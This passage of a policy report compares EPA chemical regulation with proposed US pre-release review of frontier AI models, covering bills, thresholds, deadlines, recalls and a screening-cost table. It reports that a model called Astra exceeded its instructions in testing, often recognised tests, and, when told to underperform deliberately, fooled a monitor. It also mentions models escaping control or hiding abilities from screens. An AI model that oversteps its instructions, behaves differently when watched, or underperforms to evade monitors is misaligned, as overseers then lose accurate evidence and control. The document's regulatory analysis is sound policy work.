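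Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and after any major change. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, much as chemical makers could go ahead under the 1976 law.

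Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. It is also about as long as OpenAI took from its first warning to release, so a review during that period need not have delayed Astra much. The review would be a heavier burden for minor updates, and the bill's effect would depend on what counts as a major change.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic has drafted. The bill would follow the company's published framework, which covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

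The draft makes it hard to stop a model. The department would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that sometimes exceeded its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing, might well not meet this standard. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would need strong evidence quickly, and the developer would hold most of it.

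None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. At that time, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring found support for compulsory safety rules in both parties but doubted that a divided government would agree on the details. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), states may act sooner because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the elections. Any new state rules could be short-lived, because the Senate negotiators' bill and Anthropic's draft would both override at least some state AI laws.

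## Which lessons from chemicals hold for AI models?

Most published comparisons of AI review with product approval use medicines as the example, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, called for a similar system for AI. He said drug companies do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that process "seems like the very least we should have for AI," according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

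AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines what drug approval does well. The manufacturer has to prove its product is safe and document its reasoning along the way. The FDA and the company agree in advance on "end points", the results that will count as success in a trial. The FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs its approval. But AI Now Institute doubts that the approach suits general-purpose models, because nobody knows all the uses a reviewer would have to consider.

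*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan a test for each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed every test. According to the report, however, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for them.

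Few writers have applied chemical law to AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that developers use internally, notes that pesticide makers need an EPA permit to test an unregistered product before sale. EPA's rules on test-marketing new chemicals also cover the maximum number of people a company may supply. The paper suggests similar limits on who inside a company can use an unreleased model. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites pesticide registration as a precedent for making developers register models during development, though it accepts that this would mean paperwork for models they never release. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, would apply Europe's "no data, no market" rule to uses such as facial recognition and have companies share the cost of testing.

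These works mostly discuss what the rules require, not how well EPA carried them out, so the lessons drawn below from EPA's record are this report's own inferences.

### The case against approval before release

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that hacking by AI is a legitimate concern but thinks government approval is the wrong response. Alan al-Qareh, a commentator in Sky News Arabia's *An "FDA" for AI: Is the Idea Workable?*, warns of delay and expense. He says a drug takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He also says only the biggest companies could afford compliance if it cost up to $1 billion. He would hold developers directly liable for harm and make them buy insurance from independent insurers that assess their models.

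The figures of ten years and $1 billion describe drug development, which includes years of trials in patients, so they are poor estimates for AI. The review in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would last 30 to 60 days, but delay is still a serious objection. EPA has 90 days by law to review a new chemical, yet about two-thirds of the notices in its queue have waited more than a year. A year's wait would reduce the value of an AI model far more than that of a solvent that might sell for decades.

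Insurance has some appeal because harm from AI may appear sooner than cancer from chemicals and so be easier to trace. But the AI Now Institute considers proving causation a significant barrier, and liability can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the developer and its insurer can pay.

Vice President JD Vance argued in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", as *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recounts. A revenue threshold can spare small developers most of the cost of complying. TSCA also helped incumbents by exempting products already on the market. A law that reviewed only new AI models would similarly favor developers that already had a model.

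The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, worries that a government with the power to approve AI models would punish companies it disliked, which is a particular danger for a product that people use to express opinions. This is a good reason to require the government to publicly explain its decisions and let companies appeal them.

Lawmakers can also write rules too early. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, examines SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. One projection showed the cost of that much computation falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would soon have stopped covering models of that size. A state agency could have changed the computation threshold starting in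 2027, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold.

Congress took 40 years to remove one such mistake, the "least burdensome" test, from TSCA. That delay is a reason to let the regulator adjust thresholds, and perhaps to make the law expire unless Congress renews it. It is a weaker reason to wait to regulate, because companies and their customers come to depend on unreviewed products in the meantime.

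### Products already in use

When EPA's program began, about 62,000 chemicals stayed on the market without review, and EPA never reviewed most of them. An AI law that covered only future models would create a similar but less harmful exemption. Developers replace their hosted models every year or two, so most unreviewed models would disappear without any action by the regulator. But if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), people can keep using it indefinitely.

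TSCA also kept people using old chemicals while possible substitutes waited for review, and AI review could have the same effect. In OpenAI's test of overstepping, for example, Astra behaved far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A long review of Astra would have left customers with Sol. A delay might still have been right because Astra is also much better at hacking, but reviewers should compare each new model with the one it would replace.

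A company has to notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, whereas most AI proposals concern a model's release. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and some evaluations of unreleased models in 2026 did harm outside the test setting. Limits on internal use, like those in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, would cover the period before release.

### Evidence before tests

EPA obtained few tests under the 1976 law because it needed evidence of risk or exposure before it could require them. Europe's chemicals agency has been able to demand far more because it has to show only that a company's file is incomplete. This lesson applies to AI almost unchanged, because a developer knows far more about its model than the government does. A regulator that needs evidence of danger before it can test will usually have to get that evidence from the developer.

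The main AI proposals partly avoid the problem, because they would require tests of every model above a threshold. The problem could return if a model showed an unexpected ability. For example, if a model turned out to be very good at manipulating people, which the Gottheimer-Lawler bill does not list as a danger, the regulator would need a way to order more tests without first proving that the manipulation was dangerous.

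### Production volume and training computation

Production volume is a rough measure of exposure to a chemical, but not of its toxicity. Training computation has the opposite weakness, because it roughly indicates what a model can do but not how many people will use it or for what. A regulator could therefore improve on production volume by adding toxicity data, and on training computation by adding estimates of use.

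Both also miss small but dangerous products. *Boiler Wrecks* describes a hypothetical model smaller than GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, trained only on material about nuclear or biological weapons. Training GPT-3 took about 0.3 percent of SB 1047's computation threshold. An early version of that bill also covered smaller models that could be expected to perform as well as the large ones, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

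The EU makes exceptions for such products in both fields. It set an early deadline for known carcinogens, and it can designate smaller AI models. Someone still has to notice a smaller model before it can be designated, so computation is better used to start a review than to rule one out.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Since 2016, a company has had to wait for EPA's decision, whereas before it could go ahead once the deadline passed. The change gives the public more protection but helped create the queue. Lawmakers faced the same choice with drugs. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

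Several current AI plans let developers release a model without government approval. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government can't block a launch under Trump's voluntary arrangement. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would allow release if the reviewing agency runs out of time, so a developer could gain by answering the agency's questions slowly.

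If release had to wait for a decision, however, an understaffed agency could delay a model until it was obsolete. As a compromise, the review period could start only when the reviewers have full access to the model, and the developer could release it to a limited number of customers if the reviewers miss their deadline. The developer could withdraw access if the finished review went badly. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so their release should wait for the decision.

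### Uses that nobody declared

EPA's review of a new chemical can miss how companies later use it. It can also miss another process that already releases the chemical, as happened with GenX. The problem is worse with AI because the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance. Customers also combine several models with other software, which is why the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the single model a poor target for regulation.

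The alternative is to regulate each use, which the Carnegie Endowment argues can be just as burdensome and can discourage people from adopting AI. Chemical regulators have argued for years over whether to judge a substance by each use or as a whole. For AI, it probably makes sense to test the model for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, and to leave uses such as hiring or medical advice to the regulators of those fields.

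Unlike a chemical maker, a developer that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it. A regulator could require the developer to report new kinds of use, much as EPA's significant new use rules require companies to file a new notice. But EPA has to write those rules before the use begins, and AI regulators should not face the same requirement.

### Secrecy, staff and the power to act

Confidentiality meant that outsiders could rarely compare EPA's predictions with the facts, so its mistakes were harder to find. The government's AI testing has the same weakness, because the White House had still not published its framework in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

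Secrecy protects the public more often with AI than with chemicals. Publishing a working attack on a browser, for example, would help criminals. But the government could safely publish the number of models that failed, and a panel of outside scientists with security clearances could check whatever has to stay secret.

The lesson about staff also holds, though AI review needs people with different skills. EPA fell behind partly because Congress gave it more reviews than its staff could handle. An AI agency would have far fewer products to review, but might struggle to hire qualified reviewers. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies, and that the private sector owns nearly 80 percent of global AI computing power. A fee on each developer could help pay for competitive salaries and computing time,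 though EPA's fees for new chemicals cover only part of the cost of reviewing them.

Hatheway also argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and the fate of EPA's methylene chloride rule supports her. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could halt an AI model only if it threatened enormous harm. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed AI incidents has caused deaths or damage on that scale. The judge might therefore have to decide without a comparable past case.

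A government can intervene even when its legal powers are weak. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and quotes the former Trump adviser Dean Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." A better law would let the regulator pause a release for a few weeks on modest evidence. A longer pause would require stronger evidence and be open to appeal. The Cato Institute opposes approval rules, but it agrees that an established process offers more predictability and due process than ad hoc decisions.

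### Few models, many variants

Frontier AI is unlikely to have a backlog of 62,000 products, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. *Certified Safe* cites the small number of companies as a reason to expect approval to work. A regulator could thoroughly review every new frontier model, which EPA could never do for every chemical.

The difficulty is that one AI model can have many variants. A developer may update a model many times, offer it with different safeguards, or let customers train it further. Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra, carries out most of the hacking requests that the ordinary version refuses, so testing one variant may reveal little about another. EPA ran into much the same problem when it tried to test one member of a chemical family and apply the result to the rest.

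### Changes after release

A molecule stays the same after EPA reviews it, but an AI system can change. The AI Now Institute draws the same contrast between drugs and AI systems, and concludes that AI systems need continuous monitoring. Regulators would have to specify in each approval which changes require a new review. If every small change required one, developers might delay safety fixes to avoid the paperwork.

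Hosted models are much easier to recall than chemicals, because a developer can switch one off in minutes. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poison used in antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it.

Nobody can recall published weights, because anyone may have copied them. The closest chemical parallels are persistent substances such as PFAS, which also remain after production stops. But PFAS become diluted as they spread, while each copy of a model works as well as the original. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for hosted models.

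### Harm that comes quickly

The argument for testing chemicals before they are used rests largely on how long harm can take to appear, since a cancer may take decades. Many AI harms would show up much sooner. An attack on a power grid would be obvious the same day, although it might be hard to tell which model had helped.

This makes learning from mistakes more practical for AI, as long as the mistakes are small. A developer can notice a new kind of fraud and block it. Quick feedback doesn't help if the first mistake kills thousands of people. So the case for review before release is strong for weapons and large cyberattacks, and weaker for everyday errors that developers can find and fix. Some harms may also build up slowly, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI. A test lasting a few weeks would miss these, just as a short animal study misses cancer.

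### Tests that a model can recognize

A rat study can be badly designed or even fraudulent, as many of Industrial Bio-Test's were. Tests of AI models have a further problem, because a model, unlike a chemical, might behave differently because someone is testing it. Astra often showed awareness of being in a test, and when OpenAI told it to fail a test on purpose, a monitor missed most of the deliberate mistakes.

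Auditing the laboratory wouldn't solve this, because it could do everything correctly and still get a misleading result. Testers can make their exercises more realistic, replay real tasks, or train a version of the model to perform as well as it can, but they can't yet be sure that any of these has worked. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that builds a weapon in a test is able to build one, while a model that fails might still be able to.

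### No dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots harm against dose, and regulators use these curves to set pesticide limits. The safety factors they apply are conventions, but the result is a limit they can measure.

AI has nothing similar. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold on the coronavirus test, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a model with a slightly higher score would be, or whether dividing the threshold by ten would mean anything. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what other resources they have and how good the defenses are.

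The FDA's use of end points suggests a more modest approach. The agency sometimes accepts an early result, such as a shrinking tumor, as a sign of a later benefit. Capability tests are meant to serve the same purpose for AI, but researchers still have to show that the scores predict what people can do with a model in practice. Until they do, a regulator should treat a pass mark as a judgement and explain how it chose the number.

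### A cheap screen for AI models

Suppose developers release 200 models and major variants a year, and ten of them are dangerous. Without review, the ten would cause $1 billion of harm a year. A regulator runs a cheap automatic screen on all 200, then fully tests those the screen flags, at $1.5 million each. Assume that full tests never miss a dangerous model, and ignore the cost of the screen.

The harm could be spread evenly, with each dangerous model causing $100 million, or concentrated, with one of the ten causing the whole $1 billion. All these figures are invented. The last column of the table applies only if the harm is concentrated:

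| Review | Full tests a year | Cost of tests | Average harm missed a year | Chance of a $1 billion disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 27 | $41 million | $200 million | 89% |
| Screen catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 67 | $100 million | $50 million | 40% |
| Full test of every model | 200 | $300 million | None | 0% |

The chance of a disaster comes from multiplying the chance of a safe year by itself ten times. For the screen that catches 80 percent:

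1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Harm costs the same on average whether it is spread out or concentrated. The combined cost of tests and missed harm is $241 million for the narrower screen, $150 million for the broader one and $300 million for testing everything. The broader screen is the cheapest, even though most of the models it flags are harmless.

Concentration also affects how much the regulator can learn from mistakes and whether companies can pay for the harm. When harm is spread out, the narrower screen misses about two dangerous models a year, and the regulator can learn from each $100 million mistake. The same screen has about an even chance of going three years without a disaster when harm is concentrated (0.8³ = 0.51), and the regulator could easily take that as proof that the screen works. A company that could pay for $100 million of harm might be unable to pay for $1 billion, and no payment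 would make up for a large number of deaths.

Someone who wants above all to avoid a disaster might therefore pay for the full test of every model. Doing so would cost about $200 million a year more than the broader screen and prevent an average of $50 million in harm. If the disaster would cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, testing everything would be the cheapest choice even on average.

The example also assumes that the screen is as likely to catch the worst model as it is to catch any other. If that model is also the best at hiding its abilities, the screen will do worse than it does in the table. It is probably safest to screen only variants and send every new frontier model straight to full testing. Full tests of 15 such models a year would cost $22.5 million.

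The US government has chosen to screen AI models before reviewing them. Under Trump's June order, a classified benchmark decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and so qualify for the government's early review, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in biology.
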